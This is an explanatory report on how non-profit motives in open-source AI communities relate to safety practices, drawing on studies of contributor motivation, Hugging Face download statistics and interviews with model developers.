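# Non-profit motives in open-source AI communities and their effect on safety practices

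## What counts as an open-source AI community, a non-profit motive and a safety practice

An open-source AI community is a group of people and organisations that build, adapt and share AI models in public, so that others can download a model and run it on their own machines. Hobbyists, students, university groups, charities, public institutes, start-ups and some of the world's largest companies all take part. People often associate these communities with volunteers and academics, and credit them with motives other than profit, such as curiosity, open science or a wish to prevent a few people or companies from controlling a powerful technology. People disagree about whether such motives make anyone more careful. The disagreement is hard to follow unless "open", "non-profit" and "safe" are defined, because each word has several meanings and a project can fit one without fitting the others.

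### Open weights and open source

A trained AI model consists mostly of parameters, also called weights, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. If anyone can download the weights and run the model, it is an open-weight model, whatever else its developer withholds. An open-source model must meet more requirements. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, also has a definition for AI. It requires that users be free to use a system for any purpose, study it, modify it and share it. Weights alone don't allow much study, so the definition also requires the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build "a substantially equivalent system". The developer may withhold data that it cannot share, but must still describe where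 the data came from and how it selected, labelled and filtered them.

Most of what people call open-source AI does not meet this standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe. The same report describes a Swiss public consortium that did meet the standard, releasing the weights, data and training code of a national model. The trend is towards less disclosure. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, annotated a sample of the most downloaded models by hand. Models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79.3% of the sample's downloads up to 2022 but 39.8% in 2025, when models with undisclosed data overtook them at 43.1%. Without the data and code, downstream developers, who modify a released model or build it into a product, inherit the original developer's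 decisions as defaults, as the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* points out.

Responsible-use licences, a safety measure, conflict with the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source. They let anyone use a model but forbid listed harmful uses, while the definition requires freedom of use for any purpose. A model under such a licence therefore cannot count as open source, however much its developer publishes about the data.

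### Where people share models, and who they are

Most of the sharing happens on Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models much as GitHub hosts software. The site has more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026), a post by the chip maker's chief executive announcing an agreement to buy the company for $12.93 billion. Few of these models get much use. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of them have fewer than 200 downloads, and that the top 200 models account for 49.6% of all downloads. The second figure looks like a slip, since Longpre and colleagues give the same 49.6% for the 2,875 models that made the top 200 in at least one week between June 2020 and August 2025, but even 2,875 is a small fraction of the site's models.

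In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025) sorted the publishers of 250 widely downloaded language models into five kinds: companies with at least 250 staff, smaller companies, universities and research institutes, non-profit or grassroots groups, and individuals. They then interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects, including Meta's Llama, the National Library of Norway, the Polish SpeakLeash Foundation and EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer research group.

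A grassroots project is one that volunteers started and mostly run, even if a company or a charity pays for part of it. Grassroots projects that build a model from scratch are rare. *The AI Community Building the Future?* (2024) notes that much of the activity on Hugging Face consists of individuals fine-tuning (training further, for a narrower use) models that industry leaders had already released. Linåker and colleagues found no community-driven projects when they first sampled by downloads and discussion, so they had to add some from their own knowledge of the field.

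### Four meanings of "non-profit"

"Non-profit" can describe a person's motive, unpaid work, an organisation's legal form, or the source of a project's money.

A non-profit motive is a reason to contribute other than money for oneself or one's employer. It can be self-interested, such as wanting other programmers' admiration. Research on motives more often distinguishes between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. Intrinsic motivation means doing the work for its own sake, though studies of open source usually also count belonging and helping others. Extrinsic motivation means doing it for a separate result, such as pay, a career or recognition. A non-profit motive can therefore be extrinsic, like the desire for recognition.

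Pay refers to who is on a payroll for this work. Legal form refers to how an organization is registered. A charity can pay its staff good salaries, but it cannot distribute its surplus to owners. Funding includes money, staff time and computing power. When a company gives any of these to an open project, it is commercial sponsorship, whether or not the company gains control of the project.

Four cases show how freely these things combine.

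| Case | Likely motive | Paid for this work? | Legal form | Who funds it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer whose employer pays her to work on a project she loves | The work itself, and her salary | Yes | Her employer is a company; the project may be nothing in law | Her employer |
| A student who publishes a model to get a job | Future pay | No | None | Himself |
| A charity that lives on a chip maker's grant | Public benefit for the staff, perhaps sales for the funder | Usually | Charity | A company |
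| A start-up that gives its model away | Later profit for the firm; the staff may have other reasons | Yes | Company | Investors |

The engineer is hard to classify because she works both for her salary and out of love for the project. If she would carry on in the evenings after the salary stopped, the salary is not her only reason. But it may still explain why she gives twenty hours a week instead of two, and why she writes the documentation. Some psychologists and economists would add that payment weakens a person's intrinsic motivation, a claim known as motivation crowding. If they are right, her salary may also weaken her love of the project.

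The student is the reverse case. He is a volunteer, and any survey that counts unpaid contributors will include him, but his motive is money by the definition above. A classmate who published the same model purely for praise would have a non-profit motive.

The charity is hard to classify because it and its funder can have different motives. A chip maker gains when more people run more models, whoever wrote them, so its grant can be wholly self-interested while the people who spend it are not. The important question for safety is whether the funder can move a release date or cut a testing budget, which can't be determined from the charity's registration papers.

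Hugging Face, which was never a charity, shows that funding and control can change while contributors' motives stay the same. It raised $235 million in its last funding round, in 2023, from Salesforce, Nvidia, Intel, AMD and others. Observer's *Why Clément Delangue Sold Hugging Face to Nvidia After Turning It Down* (2026) reports that the company refused a $500 million investment from Nvidia in 2025 and sold itself outright to Nvidia a year later. The sale did not give a profit motive to people who upload models there as a hobby. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promises that the site will stay open to every model builder and won't require Nvidia's hardware, but Nvidia now decides whether to keep that promise.

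As for the start-up, a price of zero tells an observer very little about motive. Free release can win users, recruits and later customers.

Real projects can combine these types. BigScience, a research workshop that built the BLOOM language model, was volunteer, company-led and state-funded at once. It drew more than 1,000 contributors from 250 organisations. Linåker and colleagues record that Hugging Face coordinated it, that the French government subsidised its time on a public supercomputer, and that the contributors came to learn skills, publish research or give something back.

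### What "driven by" counts

Whether volunteers drive open-source AI depends on the measure, such as headcount or hours worked. For example, if a project has 90 volunteers who each work 1 hour a week and 10 employees who each work 20, volunteers are 90% of the people but work 90 of the 290 hours, or 31%.

In general, if volunteers make up a fraction *v* of the people, and each employee gives *r* times as many hours as each volunteer, then

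volunteers' share of hours = *v* / (*v* + (1 − *v*) × *r*).

If 90% of contributors are volunteers (*v* = 0.9), they work less than half the total hours once paid contributors average more than nine times as many hours each (*r* > 9). This will often be the case when hobbyists work alongside half-time or full-time staff, so a head count is a poor guide to who does the work.

Hours worked, in turn, are a poor guide to who makes decisions. A maintainer reviews changes, fixes faults and decides what goes into a project after its first release. Suppose that the only maintainers are two of the ten employees, and only they can publish a new version. The volunteers then make up 90% of the people and work 31% of the hours, but have no say over releases. Actual arrangements vary widely. Linåker and colleagues contrast Llama, where Meta alone decides, with RWKV, a model that a neutral foundation hosts,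 and with the looser arrangement at BigScience.

Another measure is share of use. Longpre and colleagues found that companies' share of downloads fell from 69.2% in the period up to 2022 to 37.0% in 2025, while individual users rose from 16.5% to 38.7% and community groups from nothing to 9.6%. Universities stayed near 9% and non-profit organisations near 5%. These figures may overstate the shift from companies to amateurs, for two reasons. First, the label "user" covers any account without an organisation, including a salaried engineer's personal account. Second, many popular accounts repackage other people's models to run on ordinary computers. One such group, lmstudio-community, took 16.4% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, against 9.6% for DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind some of the most popular originals. If each download were credited to whoever trained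 the original model, companies would regain a good part of the amateurs' share.

Downloads are only a proxy for use, since automatic software repeatedly fetches some models without putting them to real use. Mozilla instead measures traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models. Eight of the ten models with the most traffic there in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese developers had built seven of those eight. Longpre and colleagues rejected this measure as too narrow in the users and models it covers.

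### Safety practices that an outsider can observe

A safety practice is an observable step that lowers the chance of harm. This excludes good intentions, which others cannot observe, and good outcomes, since a careless developer can be lucky.

Before release, developers can:

- filter the training data, so that the model never learns certain dangerous material;
- train the model to refuse harmful requests, and to go on refusing after someone tampers with it;
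- test for dangerous abilities, both with the safeguards in place and with the safeguards stripped out;
- give outside auditors full access;
- release in stages to progressively larger groups, or make users accept conditions first;
- publish a model card, the document that states a model's uses, test results, limits and risks;
- attach a responsible-use licence.

After release, developers can take and answer reports of faults and misuse, publish corrected versions and try to trace where copies have gone. Hosting platforms take down models that someone has modified for harmful purposes. Hugging Face is a company, so even a hobbyist's model hosted there is subject to a company's safety practice.

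The list favours practices that come before release because once people have downloaded the weights, they can copy, alter and share them where the developer cannot monitor them. Releasing a corrected version does not change the old copies. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) therefore treats release as irreversible and focuses on what developers do beforehand. Safety work also seems to be more effective when done early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that removing harmful examples from the training data can be ten times as effective against malicious fine-tuning as defences added afterwards, though it may reduce useful abilities. The precautions needed also depend on the model's size. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) asks developers to estimate the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capability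 between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them, and cites evidence that the gap widens as models grow. A practice that would be excessive for a hobbyist's small translation model may be the minimum for a very large one.

Any comparison between kinds of developer faces two difficulties. First, studies mostly rely on what developers report. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) looked for data filtering, tampering tests and staged release in technical reports and model cards, so a team that filtered its data but did not report it would get no credit for it. Second, differences in popularity can distort the comparison. *Learning From the Best* (2026) summarises work in which Jones and colleagues scored model cards from 0 to 5 and found better ones on the 1,000 most downloaded models than on the 1,000 least downloaded. Researchers who compared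 a company's flagship model with a student's little-known one could easily mistake a difference linked to popularity for an effect of motive.

Judging models alone also has limits. Mozilla's *A New Framework for Open Source AI* argues that risk depends on the whole system around a model, including moderation and the setting in which it is used, and downstream developers control much of that system.

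### Three arguments about motive and safety

The case for expecting more safety from contributors without a profit motive is an argument about haste and concealment:

1. A model is more dangerous if its developer releases it before the tests are finished, or keeps quiet about a risk that the tests turned up.
2. Money is the main reason to do either. A rival is about to launch, investors want growth, bad news drives customers away.
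3. Contributors without a profit motive lack that reason.
4. They have no other reason of similar strength.
5. So, other things equal, their models are safer.

Premise 4 is the doubtful one. An academic may want to publish first. A hobbyist may want attention, which is short-lived. Hugging Face puts the mean period of engagement with an open model at about six weeks. Recognition is a non-profit motive, but it can still make people rush. Non-profit motives can even encourage silence, if someone who believes in openness fears that admitting a risk will strengthen calls for restriction.

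The opposing case is about tedium:

1. Much safety work is slow and dull, such as documenting limits, repeating tests and answering fault reports.
2. People keep at dull work mainly because someone pays them, a customer insists, or the law would hold them liable for the harm.
3. Contributors without pay, customers or liability have none of these reasons.
4. Enjoyment, belonging and reputation don't fill the gap, because they attach to new and visible work.
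5. So, other things equal, their models are less safe.

Some evidence bears indirectly on premise 4. Linåker and colleagues cite research finding that work on Hugging Face models went mostly into improving performance and less into fixing bugs, and their interviewees said that preparing data gets less attention than training. Both findings include companies' models, though, so they can't show that unpaid people are worse. The argument also isn't strictly about motive. The job-hunting student has a profit motive but no pay, customers or liability, while a salaried tester at a charity may have a non-profit motive and a manager who checks her work. It is quite possible that companies tend to rush and volunteers tend to neglect work, in which case the answer would differ between, say, timing a release and repairing faults.

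A third view holds that motive is mostly beside the point:

1. Testing a large model takes computing power, specialists and time, and delaying or withholding it takes authority over the release.
2. A good motive supplies neither the resources nor the authority.
3. Developers with similar resources and control behave alike whatever their motives, and among developers with similar motives, those with more of both do more safety work.
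4. So differences in safety follow resources and control, and motive adds little.

Premise 1 is easy to believe. Grassroots projects told Linåker and colleagues that getting computing power is a struggle, and a member of SpeakLeash said that few people in Poland have the expertise to train such models. Premise 3 is a demanding claim about evidence. A project can spend money on a faster launch as easily as on longer testing, and its motive is an obvious possible reason for choosing one over the other. Motive may also affect who gets resources, since sponsors choose whom to support.

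Distinguishing these arguments requires comparisons in which most factors stay the same, such as a charity and a company with equal budgets, paid and unpaid contributors under the same maintainers, or one project before and after a sponsor gains control of its releases. The easiest comparison, between a large company and a lone hobbyist, changes motive, pay, resources and control at once. If the company is more careful, the fact that it pays its contributors and the size of its budget explain the result equally well.

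## Why people contribute to open-source software

All three arguments about motive and safety depend on assumptions about what contributors want and how much their motives affect what they do. Researchers have studied both questions in open-source software for more than two decades. People who release AI models may have different reasons, so these findings are only a first guess about them.

### Ten motives in three groups

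Economists Josh Lerner and Jean Tirole argued in 2002 that self-interest leads excellent programmers to work unpaid on software that anyone can use, because published code shows employers how good they are. Other researchers surveyed programmers and found that enjoyment, belonging and belief in free software also mattered. Their papers used different names for similar motives. *Carrots and Rainbows* (von Krogh, Haefliger and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 40 of these papers and merged similar motives, leaving ten.

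They used self-determination theory, the psychological theory behind the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation, to sort the ten motives into three groups: intrinsic, extrinsic, and, between them, internalised extrinsic. An internalised extrinsic motive has a goal outside the work, but one the person has made her own. For example, a programmer may at first document her code because a reviewer insists, and later because she has come to think that undocumented code is bad work.

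| Motive | What the contributor wants | Group | Non-profit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fun | Enjoyable or stimulating work | Intrinsic | Yes |
| Altruism | To help others | Intrinsic | Yes |
| Kinship | To belong to a group and work with its members | Intrinsic | Yes |
| Ideology | Software that anyone can inspect and change | Intrinsic | Yes |
| Reputation | Recognition from other programmers | Internalised extrinsic | Yes, unless it is a means to a job |
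| Reciprocity | To give something back for software or help received | Internalised extrinsic | Yes |
| Learning | New skills | Internalised extrinsic | Yes, unless it is a means to a job |
| Own use | A program that does what she needs | Internalised extrinsic | Yes at home, doubtful at work |
| Career | Better job prospects | Extrinsic | No |
| Pay | Money now | Extrinsic | No |

Up to eight of the ten motives are non-profit, and four of those eight are extrinsic. So even if extrinsic motives matter more than intrinsic ones, it does not follow that money matters more than everything else.

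In *The Shifting Sands of Motivation*, Gerosa, Wiese and colleagues (2021) asked contributors to explain their reasons in their own words. The list's ten categories still covered almost all the answers. The exceptions were a few people who had started through university coursework or Google Summer of Code, a programme that pays newcomers a stipend to work on open-source projects. They probably had several of the ten motives.

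### Two early studies that disagree

Lakhani and Wolf (2005) surveyed 684 contributors on SourceForge, a website that hosted many open-source projects before GitHub became dominant. They found that the strongest driver of effort was how creative people felt when working on the project. Roberts and colleagues (2006) studied the Apache projects, best known for their web server, and matched a survey of contributors with records of their contributions. They found that pay and status raised contributions, but intrinsic motivation did not.

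Differences between the studies could explain their conflicting results. Lakhani and Wolf relied on people's own estimates of their hours, while Roberts and colleagues used the projects' records. People who feel strongly attached to a project may overestimate the time they give it. Feeling creative may also be as much a result of effort as a cause of it, since people who work on a project for twenty hours a week get to do the interesting parts. The Apache projects also give contributors formal ranks, so people could gain status by contributing.

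The two studies also seem to conflict less when their results are compared numerically. In *Motivation and Contribution in Open Source Software*, Omidmand and Nosratabadi (2026) converted both sets of results to correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. The correlation between enjoyment and effort was .11 in both studies. For money, it was .13 in Lakhani and Wolf's SourceForge study and .22 in Roberts and colleagues' Apache study. For reputation, it was .08 and .30. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the SourceForge ones hold other motives constant and the Apache ones don't. Still, both sets seem to show a weak link between enjoyment and effort, and they differ mostly on reputation. Lakhani and Wolf's result for creativity may look weaker here because creativity is only one of several things that Omidmand and Nosratabadi count as enjoyment.

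### What contributors say about themselves

By 2020 companies employed many open-source programmers, so people's reasons for contributing might have changed. Gerosa and colleagues reused questions from three surveys of the early 2000s, including Lakhani and Wolf's. They recruited people in June and July 2020, mostly through social media, personal contacts and mailing lists, and received 242 usable responses, 46% of them through a link on Twitter. Most respondents were men, and most wrote code. They had an average of nine years' experience and spent a median of five hours a week on open source.

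Few of them lived off this work. In the paper's text, 26% received at least some money, but in its breakdown the figure is 39%. The lower figure seems to exclude the 12% who described themselves as "mostly unpaid". So roughly a quarter were paid for about half or more of their open-source work, and 61% were not paid at all.

Respondents then said whether they agreed with 21 statements about why they contribute. Agreement averaged 91% for statements about fun, 85% for altruism and 80% for kinship. It was higher still for learning, with 93% agreeing that they wanted to improve their skills. Agreement was 67% for career and 28% for pay.

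People who say that open-source contributors have mostly non-profit motives usually cite these figures, but there are three reasons to be careful with them.

Respondents could agree with as many statements as they liked. If 91% agree with a statement about fun and 67% with one about career, at least 58% must agree with both. Wanting a better job is a profit motive, so most of these contributors have both profit and non-profit motives.

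Second, the low figure for pay partly reflects how few people received any, since unpaid contributors can hardly give money as their reason. If 39% received some money, the 28% who gave it as a reason could be as many as seven in ten of those who were paid.

Third, people readily agree with pleasant statements. Before showing the list, Gerosa and colleagues asked people to write down why they continued to contribute. Only 18.9% mentioned fun and 16.6% mentioned pay, whereas people chose fun from the list about three times as often as pay. Even so, most of the reasons they wrote down were non-profit. Altruism came first (26.7%), followed by learning (22.6%) and own use (21.7%). Pay and career together made up 15% of the reasons (51 of 347).

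People's reasons also seem to change the longer they contribute. Wanting to use the software themselves was the most common reason to start (29.0%) but fell to 21.7% as a reason to continue, while fun doubled from 9.2%, altruism rose from 18.0% and pay rose from 12.4%. The differences are larger between veterans and newcomers. Of the 65 people with at least fifteen years' experience, 22 gave altruism as a reason to continue, 16 gave pay and 1 gave career. Of the 63 with three years or less, 5 gave altruism, 4 pay and 12 career. Veterans are more likely to be maintainers, so the people who decide what goes into a project may be more altruistic and more often paid than the average contributor.

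This doesn't prove that experience makes people altruistic. The veterans and newcomers joined in different decades, and Gerosa and colleagues reached only those who were still contributing. If people who want a career leave once they have a job, the ones who remain will look more altruistic even if nobody has changed. The answers about why people started also depend on memories that may be fifteen or more years old.

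The survey's respondents were also self-selected. Filling in a researcher's questionnaire for a chance to win $100 is a small piece of unpaid work, and a salaried engineer who treats open source as an ordinary job is more likely to skip it. Gerosa and colleagues accept that their results hold only for their respondents.

People may also flatter themselves when surveyed about their motives. Altruism is hard to verify, but *A Large Scale Survey of Motivation in Software Development* (Amit and Feitelson, 2024) checked other answers by comparing what some participants said with their activity on GitHub. The survey covered software developers in general, 521 of whom completed it. About 79% of participants rated their own code as high quality, yet more than a third of the changes made by those who said so were bug fixes, a worse record than that of 81% of GitHub developers. Those who called themselves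 productive made slightly fewer changes per working day (3.14) than those who did not (3.34). If developers overrate their work, they may well overstate their altruism too, since "I enjoy helping others" is a more flattering answer than "I need the money".

### How much motives tell us about the work done

A better test is whether people with a stronger motive do more work. Omidmand and Nosratabadi combined the studies that had measured this. Their search in June 2026 returned nearly 21,000 records, and 41 studies met their criteria. The main analysis uses 178 correlations from 29 separate samples with 9,632 people. Eighteen samples come from open-source software, and the other eleven come from crowdsourcing contests, citizen science, online communities and an open government platform. People in those eleven also contribute to something shared, but their tasks can be much smaller.

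They separated two outcomes that earlier researchers had often treated as one. Effort is the work people do, either self-estimated or recorded by a platform, and intention is their stated plan to continue. They classed enjoyment, altruism and identification with the community (close to kinship) as intrinsic motives. Their extrinsic motives were money, reputation, and a combined category for career and learning. They put own use and reciprocity in neither group, and left out ideology because few studies had measured it.

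| Group of motives | Correlation with effort | Share of variation in effort | Correlation with intention | Share of variation in intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | .21 | 4% | .49 | 24% |
| Extrinsic | .28 | 8% | .32 | 10% |

The share of variation in contribution that each type of motivation accounts for is the square of its correlation with contribution. Differences in intrinsic motivation account for about 4% of the variation in how much people contribute, and differences in extrinsic motivation for about 8%. These shares can't simply be added, because people who score high on one type often score high on the other. The remaining variation comes from things like free time, skill, family and job demands, and from measurement error.

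Another way to read a correlation *r* is to ask how often it would help an observer guess right. If motive and effort both follow a bell curve, then

chance that a person with above-average motivation also makes an above-average effort = ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π.

This gives 57% for intrinsic motivation and 59% for extrinsic, compared with 50% for chance. Motivation alone is therefore a weak predictor of how much someone contributes.

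Motives may still be important even though these correlations are small. Everyone in these samples had already decided to take part. If nearly all of them enjoy programming, enjoyment can't explain much of the difference between them, but it might still be why they take part. Measurement error also makes correlations look smaller than they are, and Omidmand and Nosratabadi did not correct for it.

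The gap between .21 and .28 is not statistically significant (*p* = .37). When Omidmand and Nosratabadi compared the two groups of motives within the 14 samples that measured both, the difference was also not significant (*p* = .21). In open-source software alone, the correlations were .20 and .31. So the data don't support the common belief that intrinsic motivation produces more work, nor do they show that extrinsic motivation does.

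The figures for extrinsic and intrinsic motives are also little help in comparing money with enjoyment, because the extrinsic group includes reputation and learning. Individually, money has a correlation of .25 with effort and enjoyment has one of .24. Even the figure for money is hard to interpret, because actual payment has a correlation of .34 with effort, but the desire for money has one of only .17. An employee whose job includes twenty hours a week on a project will probably work those hours whether or not the money motivates her, so payment seems to work largely by giving people time to contribute.

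Amit and Feitelson's survey fits this explanation. Highly motivated volunteers reported working 2.4 times as many hours a week on their project as other volunteers (10.8 against 4.5), while highly motivated paid developers reported only 8% more than other paid developers (27.9 against 25.8). The hours are self-reported, but it makes sense that volunteers' work depends more on how they feel about it, because they can stop whenever they like.

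The link between wanting a reputation and putting in effort seems to depend on the platform. The correlation is .35 on platforms that display points, ranks or other marks of status, and zero on platforms that don't. Only three samples come from platforms without these displays, so the difference needs confirmation, but it's plausible that people who want recognition work hardest where others can see them.

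### Good intentions and actual effort

Intrinsic motivation correlates with the intention to continue contributing at .49, the largest correlation for either group of motives. People who enjoy the work, feel that they belong or want to help are much more likely to say they will stay, but these motives are far less closely related to how much they contribute. Extrinsic motives correlate about as strongly with intention as with effort.

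To compare such differences, Omidmand and Nosratabadi convert each correlation to Fisher's *z*, a scale on which correlations can be compared fairly:

*z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)).

On this scale, the gap between intention and effort is 0.32 for intrinsic motives and 0.04 for extrinsic ones. The difference of 0.28 is narrowly statistically significant (*p* = .033), but it depends partly on one odd value. In a 2016 dissertation on Drupal, a system for building websites, altruism and the intention to continue correlated at .89. This is remarkably high, given that even two questions about people's own productivity in Amit and Feitelson's survey correlated at only .57. Without the Drupal value, the difference falls to 0.22 and is no longer significant (*p* = .078).

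The difference is also not significant when the analysis includes only published studies, only surveys, or only self-reported effort. Most of the comparison is between people who were asked about intention and other people who were asked about effort. Only three samples measured both outcomes for both groups of motives. The gap was larger for intrinsic motives in two of them and nearly the same for both groups of motives in the third. The difference pointed the same way in every version of the combined analysis, so the pattern is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

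This may be because volunteers have to find time that employees get from their employers. Another possible cause is that people describe themselves too favorably. Intrinsic motivation has a correlation of .25 with self-reported effort but only .17 with effort recorded by platforms. For extrinsic motivation, both correlations are .28. So people with strong intrinsic motives may exaggerate how much they do, or people who do a lot may exaggerate how noble their reasons are. Either would be a reason to distrust surveys in which contributors report both their motives and their effort.

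Communities vary widely around these averages. Omidmand and Nosratabadi estimate that in 80% of settings like those they studied, the correlation between intrinsic motivation and effort would be between −.03 and .43. In one 2023 study of open-source users, every motive had a correlation with effort of .67 to .72, which suggests that many respondents gave similar answers to every question. Most of the studies questioned people only once, so their data can't show whether belonging to a community makes people work more or working more makes them feel that they belong.

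### Does pay spoil the pleasure?

According to motivation crowding theory, pay might weaken an engineer's love of a project. Once a company pays her for work she used to do in her free time, she may come to see it as something she does to satisfy a manager, meet a deadline and earn a salary. If the salary later stops, she may do less than she did before it began.

According to the theory, rewards crowd out intrinsic motivation when people experience them as control, but can strengthen it when people experience them as support or appreciation. Omidmand and Nosratabadi cite evidence of crowding out from outside software. A 1999 review of experiments found that rewards tend to undermine intrinsic motivation when people expect them and must perform to get them, and a field study from 2000 found that payment reduced volunteers' effort. Roberts and colleagues did not find this effect among Apache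 developers.

Omidmand and Nosratabadi derived three predictions from the theory and tested them on their collected studies.

The first prediction was that enjoyment should matter less for effort where some contributors receive money. The correlation between enjoyment and effort was lower in settings with rewards (.10) than in settings without (.51), but Omidmand and Nosratabadi do not treat this comparison as a valid test. Only four samples came from settings without rewards. Three were citizen science projects from a single article, and the fourth was the 2023 study with the suspiciously uniform answers. The gap could therefore reflect any difference between citizen science and software.

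Contrary to the theory's second prediction, people who were paid, or who cared about money, tended to report more enjoyment than others. Across 11 samples with 2,560 people, the correlation between enjoyment and money was .21, ranging from −.21 on a site for innovation contests to .47 in an experiment with wiki contributors. In the five open-source samples it ranged from .01 to .35, so none showed the negative relationship the theory predicts.

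The third prediction was that the link between money and effort would vary more across studies than the link between enjoyment and effort, because money feels controlling in some places and supportive in others. Instead, the link between money and effort varied less. This is weak evidence either way, because the estimates of variation are imprecise and many other differences between the studies could make the link between enjoyment and effort vary.

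The positive correlation in the second test can't show how payment affects a person's enjoyment. Suppose a company hires the four keenest of ten volunteers, who rate their enjoyment at 9 out of 10 on average, while the other six average 6. If payment then lowers each hired person's enjoyment by one point, a researcher who surveys both groups afterwards will find that paid contributors enjoy the work more than volunteers do, 8 against 6, even though payment reduced the enjoyment of everyone who received it. This is a realistic possibility because companies have good reason to hire people who already like the work.

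To test whether pay crowds out people's other motives for contributing, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they start to be paid. Amit and Feitelson came close by repeating their survey more than a year later, but only one of the 27 unpaid people who answered again had started to be paid. Nobody has yet shown whether crowding out happens in open-source software.

### Whether the motives are mostly non-profit

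It is reasonable to say that open-source contributors give mostly non-profit reasons for their work. Most of the reasons in Gerosa and colleagues' survey are non-profit, whether or not respondents chose from a list of statements. Respondents may have flattered themselves, but they would have had to do so enormously to reverse that result. Most contributors are still not indifferent to money, since two-thirds of the same respondents hope that the work will help their careers.

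It is weaker still as a claim about who does the work. In Amit and Feitelson's survey, 41% of those who answered the question said they were paid for their project. Even if every volunteer had worked 10.8 hours, the figure for highly motivated volunteers, and every employee 25.8 hours, the figure for less motivated employees, volunteers would have made up 59% of the people but contributed only 38% of the hours. With the least favourable figures for volunteers, 4.5 and 27.9 hours, their share would be 19%. Some of the employees probably worked on software that isn't open, so these shares are rough at best. But paid developers can have other motives too. Three-quarters of them reported high enjoyment, about the same as everyone else, and 49% said they contribute to open source out of ideology.

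The evidence suggests that most contributors to open-source software have at least one non-profit motive, often alongside a profit motive, and that neither kind strongly predicts how much work a person does. There is even less evidence about how motives relate to the care people take in that work. Von Krogh and colleagues complained in 2012 that research had explained why programmers give time and code but not why they produce good software, and Omidmand and Nosratabadi did not examine quality either. They cite a 2014 review of research in schools and workplaces, which found that incentives better predicted how much people did, while intrinsic motivation better predicted how well they did it. If programmers are similar, a contributor's motive could affect how thoroughly she tests her work even if it barely affects her hours.

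## Why people and organisations release open models

A programmer can start an open-source software project alone because they enjoy the work, but training a large language model from scratch requires more computing power than a hobbyist can afford. Someone else has to pay for it, and their reasons matter as much as those of the people who do the work. Once a model is public, a lone hobbyist can afford to modify it. Building and modifying models attract different people, so the same motives may not explain both.

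### Expensive to build, cheap to modify

OpenGPT-X, a German research consortium, trained Teuken-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters. One of its developers told Linåker and colleagues that the training took 800,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training. A thousand GPUs could have finished in about 33 days, but few volunteers can borrow that many. The figure also leaves out the team's experiments, and many current models are far larger.

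Training is also harder to share than programming. Thousands of people can each fix a different part of a program, but a change to a model's data or design can affect the whole training run, so developers have to agree beforehand on who will contribute what. A member of the SpeakLeash Foundation, the Polish non-profit behind the Bielik models, thought that involving 300 people in training would be inefficient. Volunteers can help more easily with data and testing. SpeakLeash's community, for example, gave more than 60,000 answers to surveys about toxic text. Linåker and colleagues use the programmer Eric Raymond's terms to describe this pattern, comparing a small team's work on the model to building a cathedral and a crowd's reworking of it after release to a bazaar.

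The crowd can do this cheaply because it doesn't have to retrain the whole model. One common shortcut is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Suppose that *W* is one of the model's many tables of weights, with *d* rows and *k* columns. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all *d* × *k* numbers in it. LoRA leaves *W* alone, trains two much thinner tables, *B* (*d* rows, *r* columns) and *A* (*r* rows, *k* columns), and adds their product to the original:

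*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

numbers to train = *r*(*d* + *k*), instead of *dk*.

If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 16, there are 131,072 numbers to train instead of about 16.8 million, or 128 times fewer. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a paper on finding adapters that people made to generate child sexual abuse material, reports that 16 is the most common value of *r*, used by 47.4% of the image-model adapters that disclose it.

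An adapter is the small file that holds *A* and *B*, and its maker can share it without the rest of the model. A small set of pictures is enough to train an adapter for an image model. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) attributes the spread of adapters to these low requirements. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) counts hundreds of thousands of adapters on Hugging Face alone.

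### What the developers of 14 projects said

Most of the direct evidence on motives comes from people who build models. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 people who worked on projects of five organisational types.

| Type of project | Example | Who decides | A reason its developers gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-led | Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company | To prove that small models can compete with large ones |
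| One research institute | AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, under some influence from partners and donors | To build public infrastructure for Southeast Asia |
| Several research institutes | OpenGPT-X | The partners, as their grant agreement sets out | To make an open, reproducible equivalent of GPT-3 |
| Grassroots with a non-profit sponsor | SpeakLeash's Bielik | A core group at the non-profit | To serve Polish language and culture |
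| Grassroots with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups, with a large say for the company | To include people whom AI research usually leaves out |

The types are not always easy to tell apart. Linåker and colleagues first list Aya, a set of multilingual models, as a grassroots project with a non-profit sponsor, because its organiser was the non-profit arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere. Later in the same paper, they list it as a grassroots project with a company sponsor.

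Many interviewees wanted to serve languages that large developers had neglected. The Aya project covered 101 languages and drew more than 3,000 contributors. Its organisers found that speakers of neglected languages were especially keen to help because they knew what it was like to be left out. Masakhane, a research collective for African languages, started collecting data because earlier datasets of African languages cost more than African universities would pay.

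The same organisation often had both commercial and public-spirited reasons for releasing a model. SCB 10X, the innovation arm of a Thai financial group, makes Typhoon, a Thai model. One of its developers said that the head of AI strategy wanted a model that would be useful to all Thai people and understand their culture. The developer also said that the company couldn't compete with OpenAI on its own and hoped that sharing would help Thailand catch up. A colleague added that Thai companies want a reputation as technology leaders, and that nobody talks about a model they can't see.

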